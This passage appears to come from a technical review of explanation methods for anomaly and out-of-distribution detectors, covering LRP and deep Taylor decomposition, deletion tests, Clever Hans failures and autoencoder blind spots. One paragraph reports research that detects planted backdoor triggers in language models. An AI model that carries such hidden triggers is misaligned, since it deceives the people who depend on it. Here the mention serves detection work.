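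### Replies from LRP's developers and others

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes one remedy, a "composite" that divides relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$ in the fully connected layers and uses the $\alpha\beta$-rule in the convolutional ones. This preserves negative contributions in the upper layers, so the heatmap changes with the class again. Sixt and Landgraf accept this, but point out that with the $z^+$-rule the convolutional layers still produce a fixed pattern, which the upper layers can only brighten or dim region by region. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, the upper layers can adjust the brightness of 64 regions but not the detail within them. In ResNet-50, where the late layers mix almost the whole image, the composite did not prevent the collapse.

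Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested heatmaps from a network trained to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects on a plain grey surface. When a question is about one object's colour or shape, the relevance should fall on that object. LRP placed 85% of its relevance there on average, against 71% for integrated gradients and 43% for gradient × input. The best version of LRP used the $z^+$-rule in every hidden layer, as DTD prescribes. Switching to the $\epsilon$-rule only in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results. Switching in all the fully connected layers, as in the composite described above, gave consistently worse results. Arras and colleagues suggested that the collapse might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

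Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, to 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the heatmap did not visibly change when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer of the same category instead of the right one. They explain the difference by the network's design, which attaches an encoding of the question to the image features just above the convolutional layers. The question therefore affects the activations that determine where relevance goes, while the choice between answers happens in the last layers, which have little influence left by the time relevance reaches the pixels.

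Some similarity between the two heatmaps is expected, because the evidence for "red" and for "blue" is on the same object. But if someone retrained the last layers to answer "sphere" for every cube, the heatmap would not reflect that change either. The benchmark shows that the relevance lands on the correct object, which can happen even if the heatmap is not faithful to the layers that chose the answer.

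Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the randomisation test itself. Researchers usually compare heatmaps from before and after the model's weights are randomised, and give a better score the less similar they are. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise scores excellently, so the test favours noisy methods such as the gradient. When they covered the most relevant parts of each image with blurred patches, several LRP variants predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient methods did.

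They also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no classifier on top of them can respond to it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups have the same number of activations but one group's are ten times as strong, then by their theorem the chance that the weaker group outweighs the stronger one in a unit with random weights is at most about 3%. And in ResNet-34, where connections bypass some layers, randomising one late layer left the outputs largely as they were, so the heatmap should have stayed the same, as it did.

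These are good reasons not to rank methods by the test, though Binder and colleagues still accept it as a yes-or-no check that an explanation responds to the model at all. But they don't rule out the collapse, which Sixt and colleagues also measured without randomising any weights. The cat and dog heatmaps came from a single intact network. Some similarity between them would be natural, but the averaging makes them nearly identical.

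### Shallow detectors and the choice of comparison

A one-class SVM has no ReLU units, so it has no linear regions to leave. Its relevance passes through only one matrix of shares, between the templates and the variables, and one matrix is too few for the averaging to matter.

In the soft-minimum layer, only one root gives an exact first-order expansion. It is the root Kauffmann and colleagues use, which subtracts the score from every effective distance. The soft minimum is curved in every direction except the one in which all effective distances change by the same amount, so a first-order expansion along any other direction overshoots. In the three-variable example, the effective distances are 5.818 and 9.818 and the score is 5.80. Lowering only the far template's distance can also reach a root, but the expansion would then give that template a relevance of 9.79, well above the score being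 explained.

The next step, from templates to variables, is approximate because it treats each template's share as constant. One check is to apply integrated gradients to the whole score in the example, starting at either template. This gives the three variables 9%, 88% and 2% of the total, compared with 11%, 87% and 2% from DTD. The results are close because one template dominates.

The choice of template still matters. The first variable accounts for 10% of the input's squared distance from template one, at $(0,0,0)$, and 49% of its squared distance from template two, at $(4,0,0)$. DTD weights these comparisons 98 to 2, as the detector does, and attributes 11% to the first variable, which is faithful to the score. But suppose the templates are a machine's normal readings when idle and under load. If the machine was under load when the alarm went off, template two is the right comparison,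 and the first variable is exactly as far off as the second. The attribution doesn't show this because the score doesn't depend on the machine's state.

Other methods depend just as much on the reference point. In the test by Arras and colleagues, integrated gradients placed 71% of its relevance on the right object when the reference was an image of the average colour, but only 27% when it was black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices, including the choice of reference. For a shallow detector, then, the Taylor derivation supports the attribution where one template, or a group of similar ones, dominates, provided the reader knows which templates the attribution used.

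### Deep detectors

A deep monitor puts the same kinds of layers on top of a neural network, and the critique applies in full to the steps from the features back to the input. The Taylor derivation does not guarantee a faithful heatmap for those steps, so any confidence in the heatmap has to come from testing the particular monitor and propagation rules.

The collapse is especially awkward for monitors because of where they store what they have learned about normal data. Many use a pretrained network unchanged and fit only class means, a covariance or a memory bank on top of it. Everything specific to the monitor is then in the layers whose influence fades first. In the extreme case, where every layer conserves relevance and the product of the layers has rank one, each feature spreads its relevance over the pixels in the same proportions $c_i$, so that

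$$R_i = c_i \sum_j R_j = c_i\, o(x)$$

The heatmap is the anomaly score times a pattern that depends only on the image and the pretrained network. A monitor with different templates would produce the same pattern scaled by its own score, and both heatmaps would satisfy conservation exactly.

The problem may be less severe for actual monitors. The deep one-class detector described earlier uses the $\gamma$-rule, which keeps some negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues did not test this rule, though it approaches the $z^+$-rule as $\gamma$ grows. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring locations, so a heatmap for PatchCore should at least show roughly where the winning patch is, even if the detail within that patch no longer depended on the stored patches.

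An engineer can test the heatmap by replacing the monitor's templates with random ones, or with those of a different product, and explaining the same image again. If the score changes a lot but the signed heatmap changes only in scale, the heatmap does not explain the score. Binder and colleagues accept this yes-or-no use of randomisation. A heatmap that passes may still be unfaithful, since pure noise would also pass.

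## Tests of faithfulness and comparison with other explanations

Researchers often test an attribution by removing the variables it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Bley and colleagues used this deletion test on attributions of predictive variance.

### Why blanking pixels fails for anomaly scores

The usual version of this test, also known as pixel-flipping, replaces variables one at a time, most relevant first, with a neutral value such as black. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, how fast the output falls also depends on the replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the replacement values that removed information most efficiently also pushed images out of distribution fastest.

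Kauffmann and colleagues point out that destroying a pixel doesn't reduce the evidence of abnormality and may even add to it. Added abnormality is an unwanted side effect when testing explanations of a classifier, but it invalidates the test for a monitor, whose output is supposed to measure how far out of distribution the input is.

Suppose a monitor has a single template, $(5, 0)$, and its score is the squared distance to it. The input $(8, 1)$ scores 10, and the first variable accounts for 9 of that. Blanking the first variable by setting it to 0 moves the input further from the template and raises the score to 26. Blanking the second lowers the score to 9. An attribution that wrongly ranks the second variable first would therefore do better on the test.

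Kauffmann and colleagues delete differences instead of values. They write the score as a function of a table with one row for each variable and one column for each template,

$$\Psi_{ij} = x_i - u_{ij}$$

and delete variable $i$ by setting its whole row to zero. In the example, deleting the first variable lowers the score from 10 to 1, and deleting the second lowers it to 0. The opposite order gives 10, 9 and 0, so the correct ranking now produces the faster fall. Once every row is zero, nothing distinguishes the input from the templates and the detector must treat it as normal.

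With several templates, a partly deleted input usually does not correspond to any real image, because one pixel cannot match all the templates at once. The procedure in effect scores only the remaining variables.

The deletion test also checks only the ranking of the variables. In the earlier example, the bright image with few edges is equally far from both templates. Deleting either variable lowers its score from 8 to 0.69, and then deleting the other lowers it to 0. The test therefore gives the same result however an explanation splits the 8 between brightness and edges.

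### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Kauffmann and colleagues cut the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into more than 31 million overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, each with 147 colour values. They trained one-class SVMs on 30,000 randomly chosen patches and added up the patch scores to score a whole image. They then compared DTD with five other ways of ranking the pixels:

- sensitivity analysis, which squares the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel
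- the squared difference from the nearest support vector
- the squared difference from the weighted mean of the support vectors
- a Sobel filter, which detects edges and knows nothing about the detector
- random order

DTD's ranking made the score fall fastest for all the kernels in the main comparison. The nearest support vector came closer to DTD's performance than sensitivity analysis did. The difference from the mean did better than the edge filter and random order, but wasn't competitive.

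Sensitivity analysis fails because positive and negative differences between the input and the templates can cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the derivative of the score is proportional to the average of these differences, weighted by the shares $p_j$. Halfway between two templates at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the score is 2 but both derivatives are zero, so sensitivity analysis assigns no relevance. DTD squares the differences before averaging them and assigns the full score to the first variable.

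The nearest support vector comes much closer to DTD's performance. In further tests with exponential kernels, a family that includes the Gaussian, the two tended to perform similarly. This makes sense because these kernels concentrate nearly all the relevance on the nearest templates. An engineer who only needs to rank pixels for such a detector could use the nearest template and lose little. DTD still has the advantages that its attribution changes smoothly between templates and stays tied to the size of the score.

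The test also measures something very close to what DTD computes. Let $\delta_{ij} = (x_i - u_{ij})^2/2\sigma^2$ be variable $i$'s part of the scaled distance to template $j$. For a Gaussian kernel, deleting variable $i$ lowers the score by

$$\log \sum_j p_j \exp(\delta_{ij}) \approx \sum_j p_j \delta_{ij}$$

where the approximation holds for small differences. The right-hand side is the relevance that DTD assigns to variable $i$, apart from a reduction for templates whose distance exceeds the score. With one template the two are equal, and DTD's ranking is optimal by construction. The result is therefore evidence that DTD's approximations do little harm in a real detector with many templates. It is weak evidence that DTD would win if deletion meant something else, such as replacing pixels with plausible values.

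Other tests of anomaly explanations have the same weakness. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested four methods on a detector that scores machine sounds by their distance from normal ones in a network's feature space. They set one frequency band at a time to zero and checked whether removing the bands with the most relevance changed the output most. Occlusion did best, but it also works by masking parts of the input and recording the change. The gradient-based methods often did badly. Buck, Cosma and colleagues also retrained the detector after removing each band. A retrained detector can learn to rely on other bands, so this test partly measures how replaceable a band is rather than how much the original detector used it. The wood-planer test by Elrashid and colleagues similarly favours the map of reconstruction errors.

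### Experiments with known abnormal regions

Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether relevance is assigned to the abnormal variables by building images from two panels of 28 by 28 pixels. In a normal image, the left panel contains a handwritten digit of one class, such as a zero, and the right panel is blank. They trained a one-class SVM on normal images and tested it on new normal images, images with an extra digit on the right, and images that also had the wrong digit on the left. In the last group, both panels should receive relevance.

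The baseline was a Gaussian distribution with independent variables, whose score is already a sum with one term per pixel. Both the baseline and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) gave normal images little relevance and correctly located an extra digit on the right. When both panels were abnormal, DTD assigned relevance to both, but the baseline largely ignored the left panel.

The baseline divides each squared deviation by that pixel's variance in the training data. Pixels on the left vary a lot because people write zeros differently. Pixels on the right are always blank, so their variance is only a small constant that Kauffmann and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. If the variances are 10,000 on the left and 100 on the right, a pixel that deviates by 200 contributes 4 to the score on the left and 400 on the right, so deviations on the right outweigh those from the wrong digit.

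Kauffmann and colleagues say this explanation is partial because the score distorts the natural metric of the input space. But the baseline's attribution is perfectly faithful, since it consists of the terms of its own score. The experiment therefore compares two detectors and shows that the one-class SVM's score is better suited to these images. It also shows that DTD produces an attribution that is correct at the level of half an image when the score is reasonable, but it doesn't test which strokes within a panel should receive relevance.

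In another demonstration, they added a circle to a photograph of a grid, too faint for a person to notice, and trained a detector on small patches of the same image. DTD's heatmap showed the circle, which the edge filter missed. In another image, the heatmap marked a small defect but also some lamps, which were unusual in that image but not defects.

The text experiment, in which "fantastic" ranked high because it is rare, has no such ground truth. In a second comment, complaining about a deleted link, the most relevant words include "toilet" but also "Gordon", "authentic" and "credible", which aren't insults.

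The bandwidth helps to explain this. Kauffmann and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 10, so each word on which a comment and a template differ adds only 1/200 to the scaled distance. A template that differs on 20 words counts just 1.65 times as much as an equally weighted one that differs on 120. The attribution for each word is therefore close to a count of the stored neutral comments that differ from the new comment on that word. This is faithful to the detector, but it would give an analyst looking for the attack in a message a list of rare words.

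### Benchmarks on reconstruction errors

Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, report the most direct quantitative results for LRP on an anomaly score. They hold the input, not the reconstruction, fixed when decomposing the error, and assign each output of the autoencoder its reconstruction error as relevance. LRP then propagates it back through the decoder and encoder to the input, using rules from DTD.

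In the first test, the researchers used a database activity monitor with 21 features. They changed one feature of a normal record until the anomaly score was high, then checked whether each explanation ranked that feature near the top. The residual map easily identified features set to zero or to a random value. The researchers also searched for values that the autoencoder would reproduce well while reconstructing the other features badly, the same failure as in the two-variable autoencoder described earlier. On these records the residual map did poorly, while LRP and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, both did well. LRP was about 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than SHAP.

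The largest reconstruction error can fall on the wrong feature even without an adversarial search. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019), altering a car's recorded weight produced the largest error in a different feature. Shapley values of the errors identified altered features more often than the errors themselves did.

LRP's advantage is less clear on photographs of damaged objects. Kobayashi and colleagues used average precision, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the heatmaps matched the marked damage. The table shows some of their results for absolute errors.

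| Damage | Residual map | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor, misplaced | 0.494 | 0.888 |
| Bottle, contaminated | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Transistor, cut lead | 0.082 | 0.038 |
| Hazelnut, hole | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| All ten kinds | 0.298 | 0.328 |

With squared errors, LRP scored only 0.304 overall, against 0.298 for the residual map. LRP's lead in the table comes entirely from the misplaced transistors. Over the other nine kinds of damage, LRP averages 0.264, below the residual map's 0.278.

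LRP's heatmaps may also not reflect the errors they are meant to explain. Kobayashi and colleagues used the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers of an autoencoder with at least twelve such layers, and under these conditions heatmaps can stop depending on the deeper layers. They report that their heatmaps concentrate on the object and give little relevance to the background, but a fixed pattern that highlights the object could also do well on misplaced transistors. Propagating shuffled errors through the same network would show how much the heatmaps depend on the real errors.

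Changing the detector can affect faithfulness as much as changing the explanation method. Elrashid and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to fill in masked parts of a recording. By their measure, all six explanation methods were more faithful with this autoencoder than with the first, though average AUROC over five training runs fell from 88.5% to 86.4%.

### Which question each explanation answers

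Deletion curves can compare only methods that rank variables, and several alternatives to DTD do not rank them. In *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) sort explanation methods by the access they need to the detector and the training data. An operator will care at least as much about which question an explanation answers.

| Explanation | Question about the alarm | Form of the answer |
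|---|---|---|
| DTD | How does the score divide among the variables, given the templates the detector relied on? | A share for each variable |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | Why does this input score higher than a chosen reference? | A positive or negative share for each variable |
| Likelihood compensation | What nearby change would make the data fit the model? | A correction for each variable |
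| Counterfactual | What similar input would have received a different verdict? | Another input |
| Built-in heatmap | Which regions are abnormal by themselves? | A score for each region |
| Attribution to trusted samples | Which trusted samples does the model process in the same way? | A similarity to each sample |

For the bright image with few edges, DTD assigns 4 to brightness and 4 to the edges. The detector determines the comparison DTD uses, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients need a reference. If the reference is the dark template, both methods assign 7.31 to brightness and nothing to the edges. If it is the bright template, they assign 7.31 to the edges and nothing to brightness. Both results are right because they explain different comparisons. Shapley values and integrated gradients are the better choice if the operator knows what the input should have looked like, for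 example from the previous frame of a video.

Shapley values also need many evaluations of the score. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) adapts them to any anomaly score, including likelihoods and reconstruction errors. It uses $2d + 2{,}048$ sampled combinations for $d$ variables, which would be 8,192 for one CIFAR-10 image. In its experiments, treating only positive values as signs of an anomaly worked better than ranking by absolute value.

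Li and Ting (2025) object in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* that such sampling combines values from different inputs into unrealistic ones, on which a classifier's behaviour is irrelevant. They define attribution only for inputs from the training distribution, which would rule out explaining an OOD alarm. The objection is weaker when the anomaly score is a distance to templates, because that score is meant for unrealistic inputs. It remains serious when a neural network computes the features, because the network may respond unpredictably to the mixed inputs.

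### Do common attributions ignore the deviation?

Idé and Abe (2023) make a more fundamental objection in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*. They consider a model that predicts a quantity $y$ from inputs $x$, such as a building's energy use from the weather. An alarm sounds when the measured $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. They prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) give the same attribution for the deviation $f(x) - y$ as for the prediction $f(x)$. They call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

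Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for the deviation $f(x) - y$ as for the prediction $f(x)$, because the measured value $y$ doesn't depend on $x$ and subtracting it leaves every derivative with respect to $x$ unchanged. Suppose $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(3, 1)$, so the prediction is 7. Integrated gradients from zero assigns 6 and 1 to the inputs whether $y$ is 4, 7 or 10, even though a measured value of 7 matches the prediction and is therefore normal.

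Their alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for a correction $\delta$ to the inputs that makes the measured value as likely as possible, while staying near the original input:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \log p(y \mid x + \delta)$$

If the meter reads 10, the shortest correction that fits is $(1.2, 0.6)$. If it reads 4, the correction is $(-1.2, -0.6)$, and if it reads 7, no correction is needed. The method needs neither training data nor a reference input. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) introduces the method and argues that a corrected input is more useful than a slope for acting on an outlier.

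The proof doesn't carry over to DTD of a distance score, because it depends on the deviation containing a constant that disappears from the derivatives. In a squared distance, the template is inside the square, so it remains in the derivative $2(x_i - u_i)$. For the input $(3,1)$, moving the template from $(0,0)$ to $(3,0)$ changes the relevances from 9 and 1 to 0 and 1.

Likelihood compensation and DTD would almost agree for a score with a single template $u$. The correction that makes the input $x$ most normal is $u - x$, and squaring its components gives DTD's relevances up to a common factor. The correction has the advantage of keeping each component's sign, which squaring removes.

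A weaker form of the objection does apply to monitors that compare one prediction with one measurement. Suppose the score in the energy example is $(f(x) - y)^2$, and LRP divides it in proportion to each input's contribution to $f(x)$. For a reading of either 4 or 10, the score is 9 and the inputs receive 7.7 and 1.3. For a reading of 7, both receive zero. The total now depends on the deviation, but the ratio between the inputs is always 6 to 1, as it was for the prediction. Likelihood compensation also has a fixed ratio here, 2 to 1, because a single deviation is not enough to identify which input is at fault. The split of a distance score can change because each variable has its own deviation.

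This advantage can disappear in a deep network. The score still depends on a separate deviation for each feature, but if the backward rules collapse to a fixed pattern, the deviations affect only the heatmap's brightness. Idé and Abe's objection would then apply to DTD in practice, although their theorem does not cover it.

### Counterfactuals, built-in heatmaps and trusted samples

A counterfactual explanation changes the input until the model's decision changes. *DeepAID* (2021) applies this idea to security monitors by searching for a normal reference near the flagged input that differs from it in only a few variables, then showing the differences to an analyst. Its fidelity test measures how often replacing the highlighted values turns an abnormal input into a normal one. Using a tenth of the variables, DeepAID exceeded the other methods by more than 50%, though this test also resembles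 the method's own search goal. References taken directly from the training data did badly, especially when only a few variables could change. This is relevant to DTD because its templates are usually training points, so replacing the few variables it ranks highest with a template's values won't necessarily stop the monitor from flagging the input.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, compute the score itself from counterfactuals. For each class other than the predicted one, they find a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to that class. They measure the input's distance to each counterfactual in the late-layer feature space, average these distances, and divide by the input's distance from the training mean. OOD inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes, so a small average distance indicates an abnormal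 input. The method's AUROC was 93.50% on CIFAR-10 and 97.05% on CIFAR-100. The best of eight other detectors reached 82.90% on CIFAR-100.

The counterfactuals also serve as explanations without extra work. However, they show what would change the classifier's label, so an operator who wants to know why an image looks unlike the training data needs a different kind of explanation.

Some detectors need no separate explanation. The network in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), known as FCDD, produces a coarse grid of anomaly scores. As *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2022) describes, the average over this grid is the image's score, and an enlarged copy is the heatmap. The coarse grid therefore divides the score exactly among its cells, unlike PatchCore's map, whose largest value alone sets the score. When its training data included one marked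 abnormal image for each type of defect, FCDD separated damaged from undamaged pixels with an average AUROC of 96%. As with PatchCore, the enlarged grid doesn't show which pixels raised a cell's score. DTD could in principle trace that score back to the pixels, with the same uncertainties as for any deep network. DTD can also explain a monitor that is already in use, whereas FCDD requires a new one.

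Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute a model's output to trusted samples instead of input variables. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on the new input and on each trusted sample. If two losses move together, the model probably processes the two inputs in a similar way. The method flags an input if its loss doesn't correlate with the loss on any trusted sample. In language models with planted triggers, it detected triggered prompts with an AUROC of at least 98%.

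This attribution is most informative when the input is normal, as is the list of similar templates that explains why a one-class SVM accepts an input. For an alarm, it mainly shows that no trusted sample matches, and comparing flagged inputs with each other is more useful. In one image classifier, OOD images, adversarial images and images with a planted trigger formed separate groups, so an operator could see that a new alarm resembles earlier ones. The method requires many passes through the model, and Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on inputs already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute. DTD could then locate the variables behind that monitor's score, while the trusted samples help to identify the kind of anomaly.

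## When the score itself depends on the wrong variables

A heatmap can be faithful to the score and still miss the defect, as with the stained board whose heatmap marked the grain of the wood. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* searches for such cases systematically. It uses two datasets that record where each abnormality lies: MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, and MVTec AD, photographs of 15 industrial products and materials with marked defects. For each kind of image, the researchers built a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector, and explained their scores with DTD. They then computed

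$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{AUROC} - \text{similarity of heatmap and true defect}$$

The similarity is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and a mask of the defect, which is 100% if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. A high Clever Hans score means that the detector separates damaged from undamaged products while its heatmaps highlight areas other than the defect. The table gives the two highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD, with the similarity calculated by subtraction.

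| Detector | Product | AUROC | Similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Kernel density | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |

The similarity is a crude measure. A heatmap that evenly marks 4% of the defect's pixels and nothing else has a similarity of 20%, and so does one that evenly marks the whole image when the defect covers 4% of it. The first would lead an operator straight to the defect and the second would be useless, so the numbers mean little without the individual images. Those images show clear misses. On a perforated board, for example, the heatmap mostly marks the wood's stripes and barely marks the holes.

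A heatmap also divides up the whole score, including the part that every normal image shares. Suppose the grain adds 8 to the score of every board and a hole adds 2. Sound boards score 8 and damaged ones 10, so the AUROC is 100%, but the heatmap of a damaged board puts 80% of the relevance on the grain. The detector succeeds because of the hole, since the grain adds the same amount to every score. A high Clever Hans score therefore doesn't prove that a detector uses the wrong features to tell good products from bad ones. There is separate evidence that the real wood detector does, since its AUROC fell when Ruff and colleagues reduced its sensitivity to the grain.

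### Where the wrong variables come from

Classifiers usually pick up Clever Hans strategies from coincidences in their training data. The 2020 paper argues that anomaly detectors acquire them from their own structure, so more data would not help. (A kernel density score on large images, for instance, is close to a distance from the average training image, and grain differs from any average.)

Training on normal images doesn't determine how an autoencoder will rebuild an abnormal one. The reconstruction may not resemble any normal image, and in that case its difference from the input has little to do with the abnormality. In a photograph of a bottle taken from above, the autoencoder rebuilt a large contamination in the centre more easily than some ordinary patterns near the edge, so the explanation assigned the relevance to the edge.

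The reconstruction error can be zero even for inputs far from the normal data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) starts with a linear autoencoder. It keeps the $d$ directions in which normal data vary most, the columns of a matrix $V_d$, and rebuilds an input as $r(x) = V_d V_d^\top x$. Since $V_d^\top V_d$ is the identity matrix, every input of the form $x = V_d c$ has an error of zero, no matter how large $c$ is. If the normal data lie on the diagonal between $(-10,-10)$ and $(10,10)$, the input $(1000, 1000)$ also has an error of zero and is scored as normal.

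ReLU autoencoders can behave in the same way, because beyond the edge of the data the network's units may stop switching on or off, so its output changes linearly. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched its two-dimensional bottleneck for points with low error. One image they generated resembles none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. The problem did not appear with every choice of digits and random seed, and in some runs the low-error regions vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. Nobody can rule out the problem from the normal data alone, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching every trained autoencoder for such inputs.

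The residual map of that image is almost blank, which accurately reflects the anomaly score. In practice, nobody would see the map, because the monitor would not raise an alarm.

A deep detector can't use information that its feature extractor discards. A network trained to classify objects learns to ignore variation that doesn't help with its classes, and an anomaly may consist of exactly that variation. In MNIST-C, one alteration turns the whole border of the image white, but the deep detector's heatmap marks only the edges of the white stripes. For a zipper, it marks the boundary between the fabric and the background more than the gap in the teeth. These examples are weaker evidence than the wood grain example, because the relevance passes through many layers and the propagation rules may have caused the emphasis on edges.

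Anthony and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on heatmaps. They tested 40 detection methods on images with foreign objects or marks, such as ink on the skin next to a lesion. Surprisingly, most methods detected marks more easily when they looked more like the lesion. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, a Mahalanobis monitor had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. On the skin photographs, methods that use internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the mark's colour was unlike the lesion's, while methods based on the classifier's confidence lost 1.5.

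Red and black marks could differ in ways other than colour, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the colour charts in some photographs, and the gap remained for most methods. They also added small squares to chest X-rays for a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in all the images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect. The inputs a monitor can flag therefore depend on the features the classifier learned to use.

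They suggest that colour differences between marks tended to lie along directions in which normal images also vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score, a feature-space score, gives less weight to those directions. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions, which they identified with the colour charts, narrowed the gap for ink marks as well. Varying the colours during training gave inconsistent results. The missed marks matter because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink lowered it by 9.

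Coincidences in the training data can add to these structural problems. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers inputs that lack an object's essential features but contain something that usually appears with it. If nearly all training photographs of boats show water, a monitor may accept a photograph of empty water as normal.

Because the three detectors in the 2020 paper fail in different ways, the researchers averaged their scores after rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images. On MVTec AD, the averaged detector had a lower AUROC than the deep detector alone, which reached 87.9% over the 15 products. It also had a lower Clever Hans score, and the researchers ranked it first on the two measures combined. But a lower AUROC reduces the Clever Hans score by definition, which may explain part of the reduction. The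 averaged detector's heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped the defects more often, though they were still far from matching the masks. The researchers expected it to generalise better but did not test this under new conditions.

### A detector that relied on fine noise

Kauffmann and colleagues later showed how a flaw revealed by a heatmap led to a failure. Their 2024 preprint, which the Berlin research institute BIFOLD says has since been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examines D2Neighbors, the detector that measures a soft minimum of pixel distances to the training images. D2Neighbors averaged an F1-score of 0.92 on five MVTec AD products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood). F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of defects caught, and a perfect score is 1.

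The pixel heatmaps looked reassuring because most of the relevance was on the defects, though some was in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues also divided the score among spatial frequencies, from broad shading to pixel-sized detail, to find out what the background contributed.

They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$. These patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so transforming an image and then transforming it back changes nothing:

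$$\sum_k v_k v_k^\top = I$$

Placing this pair of steps in front of the detector leaves every score as it was, but creates a layer of frequencies to which relevance can flow. For the difference $\Delta = x - u_j$ between the input and template $j$, the squared distance splits into

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_k \underbrace{\Delta_i\, v_{ki}\, (v_k^\top \Delta)}_{\text{pixel } i \text{, frequency } k}$$

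Each template's relevance follows these proportions. Summing over frequencies gives the usual squared difference $\Delta_i^2$ for each pixel, and summing over pixels gives $(v_k^\top \Delta)^2$ for each frequency.

An image with two pixels has only two frequency patterns. Both pixels change together in the low-frequency pattern, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and in opposite directions in the high-frequency pattern, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. If the input differs from the template by $(3, 1)$, the low frequency contributes 8 to the squared distance of 10 and the high frequency contributes 2.

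| | Low frequency | High frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A single entry can be negative, although the totals never are. Here the second pixel is above the template, but the high-frequency pattern would push it below.

On the real products, a sizeable part of the score came from high frequencies: the rim of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood, and single hairs of the toothbrush. None of these is normally a defect. A pixel heatmap can easily hide this contribution. Suppose a defect changes 100 pixels by 1, while noise changes all 50,176 pixels by 0.05. Each noisy pixel has only 1/400 of the relevance of a defective one and looks blank on the heatmap, but together the noisy pixels add about 125 to the squared distance, while the defect adds 100.

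Kauffmann and colleagues then tested how this reliance affects detection when the image processing changes. They had shrunk the photographs with a fast method that keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into noise. They switched to a method that smooths the image as it shrinks it, a change that an ordinary software update could make. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the images were now of higher quality.

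For example, if the alarm threshold is 9 and smoothing removes 3 from the grain's contribution, boards with holes score 7 instead of 10 and pass inspection. Lowering the threshold to 6 would catch them. F1 depends on the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the actual loss in F1 a new threshold could recover and how much came from a poorer ranking of the images.

As a remedy, they blurred every image with an 11 × 11 filter before training and before each check. The table gives the average F1-scores. Each variant of D2Neighbors raises each pixel's difference to a different power.

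| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old, with blur | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, power 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, power 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, power 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

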